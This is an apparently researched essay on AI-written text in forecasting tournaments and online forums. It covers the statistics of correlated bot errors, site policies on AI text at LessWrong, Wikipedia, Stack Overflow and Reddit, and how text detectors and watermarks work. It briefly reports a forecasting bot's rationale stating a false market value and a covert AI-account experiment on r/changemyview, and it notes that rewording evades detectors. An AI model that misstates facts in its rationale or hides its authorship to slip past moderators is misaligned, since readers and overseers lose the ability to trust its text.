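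The basic rules in Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* still required bots to post their rationales as comments under the tournament questions. Metaculus explained in *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting* that it imports most of these questions from its regular feed, so many of them also exist on the main site. Its general comment guidelines, as published in 2025, forbid plagiarism and impersonation but contain no rule about AI-written text.

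GJ Open also has a crowd median, so it could exclude any accounts it knew to be automated. This would be harder on Manifold, because a bet moves the market price no matter who places it. The site could keep a bot from affecting the price only by stopping it from trading.

A market has another defence, because traders' influence depends on how much money they bet, not on how many of them there are. Fifty copies of a bad bot lose their stakes and then have less influence. Profitable bots gain influence, and some have been very profitable on Kalshi, where people bet real money. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million there in seven months. His co-founder predicts in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI systems will soon dominate such markets, though their company sells AI forecasts. If the profitable bots make the same mistake, they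 will all push the price the same way, and a trader who notices will need enough money to move the price back.

### Why accurate bots can add little

When forecasters make unrelated mistakes, averaging cancels most of them out. Averaging doesn't help with a mistake that everyone makes. Suppose each forecaster's error has a variance of 1, meaning that her average squared error is 1 on some convenient scale, and that no group is biased towards yes or no. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ, the average of n forecasts has an error variance of

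ρ + (1 − ρ) / n

With 50 people and a correlation of 0.1, the average has a variance of 0.1 + 0.9/50 = 0.118. If 50 bots are individually just as accurate as the people but have a correlation of 0.8, because they run on similar models and read the same news, their average has a variance of 0.8 + 0.2/50 = 0.804. That is only about 20% lower than the variance of a single bot, and adding more bots could never bring it below 0.8.

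Suppose a site puts both groups into one crowd of 100 and counts everybody equally. If the correlation between a bot's error and a person's is 0.1, the variance of the combined average is

(0.118 + 0.804 + 2 × 0.1) / 4 = 0.28

The bots have more than doubled the crowd's squared error, even though each is as good as any of the people. The site would do better to give the bots a small share of the total weight. The best share is

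(0.118 − 0.1) / (0.118 + 0.804 − 2 × 0.1) = 2.5%

which divides 2.5% of the say among all 50 bots. Even then the variance falls only from 0.1180 to 0.1176, so the site might as well leave them out.

This result depends on the assumptions. The table changes one of them at a time.

| Bots added to 50 people | Variance with all 100 counted equally | Best total weight for the bots | Variance at that weight |
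|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.281 | 2.5% | 0.118 |
| Typical error half as large | 0.105 | 31% | 0.097 |
| Correlation of 0.1 with one another | 0.109 | 50% | 0.109 |
| Errors unrelated to people's | 0.231 | 13% | 0.103 |

The people alone have a variance of 0.118, so bots that count equally still improve the crowd if they are much more accurate than people or just as varied. With the other assumptions unchanged, equal counting helps only if the bots' typical error is below about 55% of a person's, or if their correlation with one another is below about 0.14.

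The Community Prediction is a median, which protects it against a few wild forecasts but not against a large group that agrees. If 51 of 100 equally weighted forecasts are exactly 70%, the median is 70% whatever the other 49 are.

The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption, though there is reason to expect bots to make the same mistakes. In a survey after the spring 2026 tournament, the ten highest-scoring builders who replied had all used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model, and nine had used GPT-5.4. Builders seem to see similarity between models as a practical problem. The best open-source bot, nostreambot, combines several models and includes xAI's Grok because its errors correlate less with the others'. Mantic, a British startup, does something similar in an experimental system.

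Metaculus also tested bot teams of different sizes against the Pros. The top bot alone scored −4.5, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Above ten, accuracy fell as the team grew, until it levelled off at around 50 bots. Correlated errors could explain why going from two bots to ten helped so little, since in the example averaging two bots gives a variance of 0.90 and averaging ten gives 0.82. They can't explain the decline beyond ten, because in the formula adding an equally good bot never makes the average worse. Accuracy more likely fell because Metaculus added bots in order of rank, so the larger teams contained weaker forecasters.

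By 2026 the case for leaving bots out was weaker, because a good bot performed more like the whole crowd than like one person from it. Metaculus wrote in May that bots were close to the Community Prediction in accuracy. When two equally accurate forecasts are averaged and their errors have a correlation of r, the squared error falls to (1 + r)/2 of its former level. Giving a bot as accurate as the crowd half the weight would therefore remove 35% of the crowd's squared error if the correlation were 0.3, but only 5% if it were 0.9.

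A bot that copies the crowd's forecast has a correlation of 1 with it and adds no information. The 2024 tournament rules let bots use any publicly available forecast, including those on Metaculus itself, which on an ordinary question can include the Community Prediction. If a site then added the bots' forecasts to the crowd's, it would count part of the crowd's opinion twice.

These correlations are hard to measure from results alone. If a bot and a person both give an event 70% and it doesn't happen, they both miss by 70 points, even if they reasoned independently and 70% was exactly right. The raw misses of any two competent forecasters therefore look related. A more useful test is to score the crowd's forecast with and without the bots on the same questions, using forecasts the bots made before they could see the crowd's.

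### People who copy a model's number

Excluding registered bots does not filter out probabilities that people get from a chatbot and enter as their own. Metaculus's competition rules let people use AI tools as long as what they submit reflects "their own decisions and understanding". A forecaster may read a model's analysis and agree with it but may not enter its number without thinking, and the forecasts look identical in both cases.

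*Tetlock Among the Machines* reports that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and to supplement their own analysis. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he treats his firm's AI like another professional forecaster. Metaculus says its Pros use language models too, so its human benchmark partly measures people working with AI. These accounts don't show how many ordinary users do the same, or how many just copy the AI's output.

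Models can improve individual forecasts. Metaculus summarizes a 991-person experiment in which forecasters with GPT-4 Turbo as an assistant were 24% to 28% more accurate. But improving each person's forecast does not necessarily improve the crowd's combined forecast.

Suppose the 50 people in the earlier example all consult the same model, and each enters the average of its forecast and their own. The model's error has a variance of 1, like theirs, and a correlation of 0.1 with each of theirs. Each person's forecast improves, with its error variance falling from 1 to 0.55, but the error variance of the crowd's average forecast rises from 0.118 to 0.33. This is because every forecast now contains less of the person's own error but also half of the model's error, which averaging over 50 people cannot remove.

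The scoring rules encourage this. A proper scoring rule rewards each forecaster for her own accuracy and doesn't penalize her further if her mistakes match everyone else's. Hiding the Community Prediction doesn't help, because forecasters can consult a chatbot as soon as a question opens.

The damage disappears if the model is accurate enough. In this example, the crowd stays as accurate as it was if the model's typical error is about half of one person's. A model as accurate as the whole original crowd would cut the crowd's variance from 0.118 to about 0.08. So copying from the best systems of 2026 threatens crowd forecasts less than copying from the mediocre chatbots of 2023 did, as long as people choose those systems and don't all use the same one, which would make them fail on the same questions.

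### Scored numbers and unscored reasons

Scoring forecasts against outcomes helps builders correct a bot's numbers. For example, nostreambot lost 80 points on a single question because of a mistake about units, which gave its builder a good reason to fix the mistake. A false sentence in a bot's rationale lowers its score only if it makes the forecast worse, and bots sometimes score well despite such errors.

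In the Q4 2024 tournament, the top bot gave Nvidia a 3% chance of ending the year as the world's most valuable company. In its comments, the bot put Nvidia's market value at $1.2 trillion, when it was actually about $3.6 trillion. The Pros had the right figure and gave 72%. Nvidia did not finish first, so the bot beat the Pros by 124 points on that question. A bot that keeps getting such facts wrong should lose points over hundreds of questions, but those losses won't correct the error in this comment.

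A bot's written rationale may not explain the number it submits. Metaculus' own bots put each question to a model five times and submit a combination of the five answers, so an explanation taken from one run might support 60% while the bot submits 70%. Some builders also adjust the result afterwards. In one common method, they use past questions to fit a curve that converts a model's raw probabilities into better calibrated ones. Metaculus found that this improved bots' Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on yes/no questions. Others cap their forecasts so that a misreading can't produce a 99% forecast that is badly wrong. These steps can make the numbers well calibrated, but they leave the prose as overconfident or underconfident as the model wrote it.

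Bots' explanations have the form of careful forecasting, but a model can produce that form while inventing a fact at every step. The standard prompt for Metaculus' bots has the model write down how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and how the question could resolve either way, and then give a probability. It also states that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. These are sensible habits, and a developer might go to a forecasting site looking for text that shows them.

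Metaculus ran 65 of its own bots in spring 2026, and they answered an average of 307 questions each. If each forecast came with one rationale, those bots alone wrote about 20,000 rationales in just over three months, nearly all to the same outline. Some of the practice questions Metaculus lists from the summer 2025 bot tournament each have 193 to 296 comments from about 110 forecasters. The list doesn't identify the commenters, but compulsory bot rationales would explain counts this high.

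People's comments on Metaculus don't receive accuracy scores either, and people can also be right for the wrong reason. But they choose when to comment, and other users can ask them where they got a figure like the $1.2 trillion. Metaculus also considers how clearly people explain their reasoning when it selects its Pros, and it sometimes gives prizes for comments. The tournament rules only require bots to provide a rationale and set no standard for its quality.

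A developer who wants examples of good reasoning might keep only the rationales that came with accurate forecasts. The Nvidia comment would pass that filter. Selecting bots by their average score over a few hundred questions would be more reliable, but that score still measures the final forecasts, after any combining and adjusting, rather than the written rationales. The developer could instead discard everything from registered bot accounts, which is easy because they are labelled, but that would not remove the explanation that a person copied from a chatbot along with its 70% forecast.

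## How well rules and moderators keep AI-written text out

A site can exclude declared bots by their labels, but excluding text that people copy from chatbots without saying so requires a rule against it and someone who can recognise it. LessWrong, Wikipedia, Stack Overflow and many subreddits have such rules, which differ in how much they forbid and in what moderators accept as evidence.

| Site | Forbidden text | Enforcers | Main evidence | Known result |
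|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong (since March 2026) | Model-written or heavily model-edited text outside a labelled block | Site moderators and an automatic detector | Detector score, moderators' own reading | Many rejected submissions; unknown share gets through |
| English Wikipedia (since March 2026) | Article text that a model wrote or rewrote, with two exceptions | Volunteer editors and administrators | Bad sources, leftover chatbot phrases, the editor's other edits | Many reports and deletions; unknown share gets through |
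| Stack Overflow (since December 2022) | Any post that a model wrote or reworded | Volunteer moderators | Disputed between moderators and the company | Fewer posts and newcomers, more upvotes per answer |
| Reddit | Depends on the subreddit | Each subreddit's volunteer moderators | Writing style, account history | Varies; r/changemyview missed a months-long experiment |

### LessWrong's move from trust to a detector

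LessWrong's 2025 rule mostly relied on authors' honesty. The *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* asked anyone who used a model as a writing assistant to spend at least one minute on every 50 words, leave out anything they had not verified or did not understand, and vouch for the whole result. Reading 50 words takes 12 seconds at 250 words a minute, so the minimum allows time for a few readings and some edits, but hardly any for checking sources. Moderators could not tell from a finished post how long its author had spent on it.

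Moderators could judge whether a post met another of the policy's conditions, which told authors not to use "the stereotypical writing style of an AI assistant". In *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, the moderators wrote that this condition had amounted to a ban on using models. They had enforced it mostly consistently on new users but "very inconsistently" on existing ones, and they blamed the inconsistency on how they had set up moderation. Approved users' posts appear without further review, so a moderator might see one only after many readers had.

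The 2025 policy allowed some openly presented AI text. Authors could put a chatbot transcript in a collapsible section if they labelled it and the post made sense without it. They could also quote a model's output to discuss it if they identified the model and the prompt. An AI agent could publish without a human partner if it had little-known information and good reason to believe that releasing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

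The March 2026 rule requires authors to put all "LLM output" in labelled blocks. This includes any draft written by a model, however thoroughly a person edits it, but not a person's draft that a model has lightly edited. A detector scores everything outside the blocks, and the site automatically rejects any post that scores above a threshold. The moderators extended this automatic rejection from new users to established ones and announced that they would lower the threshold.

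The site has a stricter rule for first-time writers, who may not use any AI text in their submissions. Moderators compare a first post to a job application and are unlikely to approve one made up largely of labelled blocks.

Under the new rule, established authors may publish as much labelled AI text as they like, as long as readers don't object. One moderator called it almost strictly more permissive than the old rule, which is a fair description of the rules as written. In practice, the new rule is stricter for established authors who had been ignoring the old one without consequences.

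The rule's boundary remains vague. A footnote on what counts as "substantially" edited reads "We'll know it when we see it." One user asked whether describing a mental process as "having reached equilibrium", as a model had, would count as borrowing its language. Answering a similar worry, a moderator said the rule covered whole phrases, such as the headings that chatbots often use, not useful terms.

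When Neel Nanda asked about his own posts, the moderators' answers depended partly on how the posts read. One moderator said the posts did not trigger his "slop-detector", and another commenter reported that they scored 0.0 on the site's software. Someone else later complained that the real rule seemed to be an AI detector, "including the one in his head", rather than the rule in the announcement. Under such a rule, two authors could use a model equally heavily, and only the one whose text still sounded like a model would be caught.

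The available figures suggest that the site stops a lot of AI-written text. A moderator described receiving about a dozen obviously AI-written posts a day, which took 5 to 15 minutes to skim and reject. A critic of the policy counted 507 accepted posts in February 2026, or about 18 a day. If both rates held in the same month, moderators judged around two in five submitted posts to be obviously AI-written. This estimate is rough because the figures may come from different months and nobody has independently checked the rejected posts. The critic also found only about 12 manual rejections for AI writing in six months, so software seems to have made most of these decisions even before the new rule.

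None of this shows how much AI-written text the site fails to stop. During the discussion of the 2025 policy, one commenter argued that people and software had learned to recognise the chatbot prose of mid-2024, and that newer models no longer wrote that way. Someone who seems to be a moderator replied, agreeing that it had become much harder within a month or two to tell which new submissions were AI-written. They thought the team was still fairly good at it but expected this to end within months.

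### When authors label their own posts

The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, at first relied on authors alone to label AI-written text, asking them to disclose it at the top of a post. Some people added unnecessary disclosures when they had used no AI or had used it only for research. Others published low-effort AI posts and claimed at the top that they had edited them substantially and endorsed them.

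In July 2026 the forum's moderators began running Pangram's detector on every post. They had already used it to settle doubtful cases and considered it remarkably accurate. Each post now gets one of four categories, from no label to "~Entirely AI Written". The moderators set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI writing would get no label, and authors can dispute a label they think is wrong.

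Authors can also see how the forum will label a post while it is still a draft. This helps honest writers avoid a public mistake, but it also lets anyone keep rewording an AI-written post until the label disappears.

The forum discourages low-quality AI posts and makes them less visible, but it does not ban AI-written text. One daily reader complained that, as a result, 15 to 20 new posts appeared each day, mostly from new accounts, and that labels did not appear in the list of titles. Labels save time only if readers can see them before they start reading.

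### Labelled blocks as data

LessWrong's blocks could be useful for building a clean corpus, because they separate a model's words from the author's within the same post. Each block has a header naming the model, and the page's HTML wraps the block in a tag that also records the name. A program that collects posts can therefore delete every block without guessing from style.

A researcher could also test detectors on the blocks, which contain text from known models on the subjects LessWrong members write about, by measuring what share of the text each detector flags. The sample would be biased, though, because authors who hide their use of a model may reword its output to disguise it, which authors who label the output have no reason to do.

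Deleting the blocks removes only the AI-written text that authors put in them. Suppose models write 10% of the words on a site, and authors put 60% of those words into blocks. Of every 1,000 words, 100 come from models, and a program can remove 60 of them. The remaining 940 words include 40 unlabelled words from models, so 4.3% of the remaining text is still AI-written.

The blocks also don't show exactly which text a model wrote. Authors may put LLM output in a collapsible section without a block if the section contains nothing else, so a program that looks only for the tag would miss it. Older posts have no blocks. Some blocks also contain human work. A user who planned to edit a model's summary heavily was told to label the block "LLM+Human", and a moderator suggested that anyone quoting a suspicious passage from elsewhere could label it with its author's name and "suspected LLM usage".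 A careful developer would treat such blocks as text of uncertain authorship, not as samples of a model's writing.

Readers found the blocks marking AI-written text hard to see. The announcement contained a demonstration written by Claude Opus 4.6, and some readers thought the model had written only the paragraph beside its name. One nearly complained that the moderators had broken their own rule. Once a reader scrolled past the header, the main sign of the model's text was its sans-serif typeface. Gwern had tried the same contrast for editors' insertions on his own website, but said that even he often missed it, and he switched to a typewriter-style font.

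Oliver Habryka, the administrator who defended the design, wanted it to be subtle. He thought curious readers should be able to find out where a passage came from within about five seconds, but didn't need constant reminders. He also thought a large, obtrusive box would discourage authors from using the blocks. Nanda's complaint that readers would skip labelled text gives this some support. But readers who don't notice a label can still mistake a model's "I was surprised" for the author's.

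A developer doesn't face this trade-off, because a program can read a tag no matter how faint the typeface is. But this works only if the tag stays with the text. One reader followed LessWrong through a feed reader, which displays posts from many sites in its own format. It ignored the tag, so he saw nothing separating the model's paragraphs from the author's. Software that strips web pages down to plain text for training could also drop the tag, leaving Claude's words in the corpus under a person's name.

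### Wikipedia's bans

English Wikipedia tightened its rule in two steps. The first was a guideline of 24 November 2025 against using models to generate new articles "from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It did not cover model-written sections added to existing articles. Adair (2026) reported in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that many editors had regarded the guideline as a placeholder. On 20 March 2026, editors replaced it with a ban on using models to generate or rewrite any article content. The vote was 44 to 2, although Quartz gave it as 40 to 2.

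Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models makes two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing and adopt some of them after review, provided the model adds no content. They may also use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, under separate guidance. The guideline warns that even when copyediting, a model can change a sentence so that the cited source no longer supports it. LessWrong's moderators similarly worried that a model editing a draft could change it so that it no longer matched what the author believed.

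The guideline also warns that some people naturally write like language models, so style alone does not justify sanctions against an editor. It is better to consider whether the text meets Wikipedia's core content policies and what else the editor has recently done.

Wikipedia's citations give it an advantage over LessWrong. If a reviewer opens a cited article and finds that it doesn't support the sentence, she can remove the sentence without establishing who wrote it. A forum post that says "this felt off to me" has no source to check. But an editor can paste five paragraphs into Wikipedia within a minute, while a reviewer may need an hour to track down their references.

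Editors are supposed to check AI text before they post it. NicheSports, a Wikipedia editor quoted by the news site The Slop, argued that almost nobody reviews AI text well enough to meet the content policies, but that most people think they do. If so, a rule requiring review would fail even among honest editors, which is a reason to prefer a ban.

Volunteers do most of the enforcement. Wikipedia editors founded a group called AI Cleanup in 2023, and by early 2026 it had more than 200 registered members, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content while other language editions take a softer approach* (2026). Since August 2025, editors have also been able to nominate suspected AI articles for speedy deletion, which skips the usual discussion of about a week. A nomination requires solid evidence, such as a phrase meant for the chatbot's user ("Here is your Wikipedia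 article on") or a citation to something that doesn't exist.

Innocent editors rarely leave a chatbot's opening line or nonexistent references in their text, but these signs mainly catch people who didn't read what they pasted. Someone who deletes the opening line and checks that the references exist would leave neither sign. Ilyas Lebleu, who founded AI Cleanup, called speedy deletion a "band-aid" and expected the larger problem to continue.

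Wikipedia has since added software that acts earlier. A filter has logged edits that may contain AI-written text since December 2025. On 24 September 2026, English Wikipedia turned on a tool that warns editors when they paste text carrying hidden data from a major chatbot. The warning can remind editors of the rule before they break it, without a volunteer having to accuse them of anything. But the tool can't recognise AI text that no longer carries the hidden data.

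German Wikipedia had adopted a wider ban in a vote that ended on 15 February 2026. It covers discussion pages as well as articles, whereas the English guideline covers only article content. The German ban forbids editors to copy a model's suggested wording, except for corrections to spelling and grammar. Editors may still use AI for translation if they check it fully, and for research if they evaluate the results themselves. Discussion pages are the part of Wikipedia most like a calibration-norm community, because editors explain and defend their decisions there, but some supporters of the ban thought it excessive to include them.

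The German proposal passed by 208 votes to 108, or 65.8%. Several opponents argued that such a major decision should need a two-thirds majority, which would have been 211 of the 316 votes. Others objected that the site had no reliable enough way to prove a violation. Under the policy, administrators can permanently block repeat offenders, but only on very clear evidence, and they must not block anyone in doubtful cases. This protects people who merely write like a chatbot, but it also means that a careful violator who denies using AI will usually escape a block.

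There is little evidence on how well rules and moderators keep AI-written text out. In 2024 a former Wikimedia member from Spain said that AI-written articles had peaked after ChatGPT's launch and then levelled off because of volunteers' work. But an English reviewer in 2025 described being flooded with "horrendous drafts", and 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reported that editors were "being overwhelmed" by cases involving language models in the months before the ban. More reports could mean either that there was more AI-written text or that more people were looking for it. Researchers would have to estimate how common AI-written text was in articles created before and after March 2026, including those that volunteers deleted, to learn whether the ban worked.

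### Stack Overflow's ban and the moderators' strike

Stack Overflow's moderators acted much sooner, banning ChatGPT answers on 5 December 2022, five days after the chatbot's release. They explained that the answers were often wrong but usually looked plausible, and took almost no effort to produce. The volunteers who read and voted on answers could not keep up with people who posted text without checking it.

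Moderators began deleting suspected AI answers and suspending the users who posted them. At the end of May 2023, Stack Exchange, Inc., the company that runs the network, told them to stop in nearly all cases. It argued that moderators were wrongly accusing people and driving away genuine contributors. Moderators replied that they could no longer remove answers they were sure were AI-written, and that the company's private instructions were stricter than its published ones. On 5 June many of them went on strike. They stopped much of their routine work, including handling user reports, until August, when they and the company agreed on what evidence moderators could act on.

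Both sides had a reasonable concern. On a site of that size, a detector that wrongly flags a few percent of human answers would accuse many people. But a human moderator who sees a user post ten long answers on unrelated subjects within an hour has better evidence than a detector score. Neither side could determine how often moderators were wrong, because nobody had an independent list of which answers were AI-written.

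Stack Overflow kept the ban, which covers text that a model wrote or reworded. Other sites in the network can set their own rules. The company also built AI products, and in 2025 it introduced AI Assist, a chatbot that draws on the site's archive. The chatbot's replies appear in a separate conversation, not as answers under a question. Offering it is therefore consistent with the ban if the aim is to keep the archive human-written, though newcomers may find it odd that they can't post AI answers on a site that provides them.

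Stack Overflow banned AI-written text the same week ChatGPT was released, so researchers separated the two effects by comparing the site with a forum that had no ban. If posts fell by 30% on Stack Overflow and by 20% on the other forum, for example, they would attribute 20 percentage points of the drop to ChatGPT and the other 10 to the ban. They found that the ban reduced the number of posts and first-time contributors on Stack Overflow but increased the number of upvotes per answer.

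This comparison works only if ChatGPT would otherwise have affected both forums equally. Programmers started using chatbots early, so ChatGPT may have drawn more people away from Stack Overflow than from the other site, and their departure would then be wrongly attributed to the ban. The forums may also have been diverging already, as Ibrahim and Zaki found for some kinds of Reddit board.

The number of posts falls when the site removes AI-written answers, as intended, but also when people who would have written good answers go elsewhere, so a fall could be a success or a failure. The fall in first-time contributors is more worrying, because every experienced member was once a newcomer. But some of the missing newcomers might have posted chatbot answers for a few days and then left.

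Upvotes per answer can rise without anyone writing better answers. Suppose 100 answers share 300 upvotes, an average of 3. If 20 of them are AI-written and have one upvote each, deleting them raises the average to 3.5. Readers benefit because they have fewer poor answers to search through. But if voters spread the same 300 upvotes over the remaining 80 answers, the average rises to 3.75 whatever the quality of the deleted ones. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need experts to grade a sample of answers without knowing each answer's date or site.

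The events of 2023 don't isolate the effect of enforcement. When the company restricted enforcement, ChatGPT had already been available for six months, but the moderators' strike began within days, and they stopped much of their other work too. Any change in the site's answers that summer could have come from either the restriction or the strike.

### Reddit's many rules

Reddit leaves most decisions about AI-written text to the moderators of each subreddit. Lloyd and colleagues examined the rules of more than 300,000 subreddits for *AI Rules?* (2024) and found that few had rules about AI, although the number that did more than doubled within a year. These rules were more common in large subreddits and often concerned images. A developer who treats Reddit as a single source therefore combines subreddits that forbid AI-written text with many more that have no rule about it.

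The fifteen moderators interviewed for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* had no dependable detector and relied on signs that were slow to check and sometimes wrong. They still thought they had somewhat limited the disruption, partly by discussing with members what the community would accept. A rule can help even if moderators catch no one, because some people obey it once they know it exists.

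In the r/changemyview experiment, a Zurich team knowingly broke the subreddit's rule on AI-written text. The moderators missed the team's accounts, but Reddit's spam filters eventually hid the posts of most of those accounts. The filters may have reacted more to the accounts' behaviour than to their prose, so this is little evidence that the filters would stop a long-standing member who pastes in a chatbot's answer.

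Reddit publishes counts of the posts and comments that moderators and staff remove. It has sorted them by categories such as spam and harassment, not by whether a model wrote them, so the counts don't show how much AI-written text was removed. Even an exact count of removed AI posts would leave out those that nobody recognised as AI-written.

After the experiment became public in 2025, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that the company would work with outside services to confirm that users are human without learning their identities. This would make it harder to run dozens of fake accounts, but it would not stop real people from posting AI-written text without disclosing it, since they would pass the check.

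### What a ban achieves if people hide their use

Opponents of Wikipedia's ban argued that it rewards people for lying, and GreenLipstickLesbian, an editor quoted by The Slop, said it gives people an incentive to deny using AI. Whether this makes a ban self-defeating depends on how many people obey it and how many violators moderators catch.

Suppose that without a ban, people would post 100 AI-written texts on a forum, 40 with a label and 60 without. The forum then bans them all. People stop posting 20 of the labelled texts and post the other 20 without a label. They also stop posting 10 of the 60 texts that never had a label. That leaves 70 unlabelled texts if moderators catch none, compared with 60 before the ban. If moderators catch 10%, 63 remain, still slightly more than before. If they catch 30%, 49 remain and readers are better off. In this example, moderators must catch more than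 about 14% for the ban to reduce the number of unlabelled texts.

Even weak enforcement can be worthwhile if many people respect the rule. LessWrong's labeled blocks should make its rule more likely to be worthwhile, because they give honest authors a permitted way to publish AI-written text, which German Wikipedia doesn't offer for articles. But this helps only if authors are willing to use the label. Nanda said that if the rule had applied to his earlier posts, he would have broken it or published them on his own blog.

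A ban can change who posts. The essay against LessWrong's 2026 rule argued that scrupulous members would stop using models while others kept using them, wrote faster and produced a growing share of the site's posts. On the EA Forum, a member who worked over 60 hours a week said that other members' hostility to AI-written posts discouraged them from sharing ideas. People who struggle to write in English may also give up posting if they don't know about the exceptions for translation. Some of these people would have used a model carefully, and a site that loses them loses their ideas along with some AI-written text.

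Enforcement also affects which AI-written posts remain on a site. Moderators catch posts that sound like a chatbot but miss those from people who disguise the style or use a newer model. If a developer later collects the site's posts, the AI-written ones will mostly be those that the moderators' methods could not recognise.

Filtering posts with a detector can make a site seem to have less AI-written text than it does. Suppose a site automatically rejects every post that its detector flags, and a developer later runs the same detector, with the same threshold, on the published posts. It will flag none, however many AI-written posts it missed the first time, and she may conclude that the site has no AI-written text. She would need a detector that makes different mistakes to find the posts that the first one missed.

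## Whether detectors can clean a collection of posts

A developer who downloads posts from these sites can run her own detector over them and discard whatever it flags. The detector's error rates determine how much AI-written text this removes and how much human writing is lost with it. Those rates vary with the length of the text, its language, and the detection method.

### How detectors work

Language models tend to choose likely words, so another language model can usually predict their text better than it can predict a person's. Suppose a post contains the sentence "The committee will probably delay the vote." A detector feeds it to a language model one word at a time. After "delay the", the model gives "vote" a 50% chance, "decision" 30% and "meeting" 20%. (A real model would divide the probability among tens of thousands of tokens.) The natural logarithms of these probabilities are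 −0.693, −1.204 and −1.609, and their average, weighted by the probabilities, is −1.030. The logarithm for "vote" is 0.337 above this average, and the one for "meeting" is 0.580 below it.

Fast-DetectGPT, the detector behind several of the Reddit estimates, adds up these differences over the whole text. Ibrahim and Zaki give its formula, which in words is

score = Σ (log-probability of the actual word − expected log-probability) / √(Σ variance of the log-probability)

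A high score suggests that a machine wrote the text. The variance in the example is 0.133, so "vote" by itself scores 0.337 / √0.133 = 0.92. That is very weak evidence, because plenty of people would also have written "vote". Detectors need long texts because the top of the fraction grows with the number of words, while the bottom grows only with the square root of that number. Nine equally predictable words in a row would score 2.77.

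A chatbot that writes about an unusual subject will use words to which any model assigns low probability. Binoculars allows for this by using two related models. It measures surprise as the log-probability with the minus sign removed, and divides the first model's average surprise at the actual words by its expected surprise if the second model had chosen them. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text. If the second model gives "vote" and "decision" 40% each and "meeting" 20%, the expected surprise is 1.08, so the ratio is 0.69 / 1.08 = 0.64 for "vote" and 1.61 / 1.08 = 1.49 for "meeting".

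Pangram's detectors are classifiers trained on texts known to be human or AI-written. Their developers adjust a program until it tells the two apart. Open Pangram started as a small Llama model, which its developers trained to sort English text into human, AI-edited and AI-generated. It would convert the sentence about the committee to numbers and run them through the model to produce a score. A classifier can learn habits of style that predictability doesn't capture, but it may do badly on kinds of writing that were missing from its training examples. It also gives no checkable reason for its answer. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) contrasts detectors with plagiarism software, which can identify the copied source.

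Watermarking requires the cooperation of the company that makes the model. In one common design, a secret key and the preceding word select a random half of the vocabulary as "green", and the model slightly favours green words. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can count the green words. In 16 words of text without a watermark, about 8 would be green. Twelve or more would be green by chance 3.8% of the time, so a count that high in such a short text proves little. The same proportion is stronger evidence in a longer text, since 48 or more green words out of 64 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 texts.

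The false positive rate of a watermark check can be calculated, and it does not depend on who wrote the human text. But many AI posts may carry no watermark, because people can run open models on their own computers without one and companies may decline to add one. According to Chambers and Kelley, OpenAI has held back its watermarking tools, saying that it was wary of stigmatising AI use among people who rely on it to improve their writing, such as non-native English speakers. If watermarked models wrote 60% of a forum's AI text, and the check caught 95% of that text, it would catch only 57% of the forum's AI text overall.

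Rewording generally lowers the sensitivity of detectors of every kind, because it replaces some of the words they measure.

### What cleaning leaves behind

Take a million posts, of which 24% are AI-written, the share that Visokay and colleagues estimated for web pages. A detector with a sensitivity of 90% removes 216,000 of the 240,000 AI-written posts and leaves 24,000. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also discards 7,600 of the 760,000 human posts. Of the 776,400 posts that remain, 3.1% are AI-written. In general,

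share left = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − FPR)]

where p is prevalence and s is sensitivity. For short or AI-edited posts, a sensitivity of 50% may be more realistic. The table also shows a forum where only 3% of posts are AI-written.

| Prevalence before | Sensitivity | AI-written posts left | Human posts discarded | AI-written share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 90% | 24,000 | 7,600 | 3.1% |
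| 24% | 50% | 120,000 | 7,600 | 13.8% |
| 3% | 90% | 3,000 | 9,700 | 0.3% |
| 3% | 50% | 15,000 | 9,700 | 1.5% |

The false positive rate has almost no effect on the last column. Even if it fell to zero, the figure in the first row would still round to 3.1%. To get below 1% from a prevalence of 24%, the developer needs a sensitivity of about 97%. On the forum with less AI-written text, she reaches a low share easily, but a larger fraction of the posts she discards are human (39% at 50% sensitivity).

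The share of AI-written text in a clean corpus must be known as well as low, and it is harder to know the share than to reduce it. The developer can calculate the 3.1% only if she knows that her detector's sensitivity is 90%. If it is actually 70%, because people have switched to newer models or edit the output more, 8.7% of the remaining posts are AI-written, and she could not discover this from the cleaned collection.

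### Error rates by length

In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) tested three training-free detectors on encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews. They cut each passage to between 10 and 200 tokens and set a separate threshold for each length, so that each detector would flag about 5% of human passages. Binoculars, the best of the three, caught 10.5% of AI passages at 10 tokens, 29% at 100 and 59% at 200. If 24% of a million 100-token posts were AI-written, Binoculars would remove about 70,000 AI-written posts and 38,000 human ones, and 19% of the remaining posts would still be AI-written.

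The simplest detector tested, which uses only the average log-probability, caught 36% of the AI texts at 200 tokens. It would need an estimated 1,100 tokens to catch 80%, but that is an extrapolation, since no text tested was longer than 200 tokens. All the AI text came from two small open models.

A threshold that works for essays can fail badly on comments. The average of a few words fluctuates more than the average of many, so more human texts cross the line by chance. If the average human score does not change with length, a threshold with a false positive rate of α at length n₀ has, at length n, a rate of

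1 − Φ(z√(n/n₀))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the point that a normal variable exceeds with probability α. A rate of 1% becomes 5.0% at half the length and 12.2% at a quarter. Real detectors did not all behave this way. When Janga and Zhan set the threshold on 200-token passages to flag about 5% of human text, Binoculars wrongly flagged 29% of human passages at 10 tokens. The log-probability detector flagged only 1%, because human text looks less predictable to it when there is little context. It paid for this by missing nearly all the AI text.

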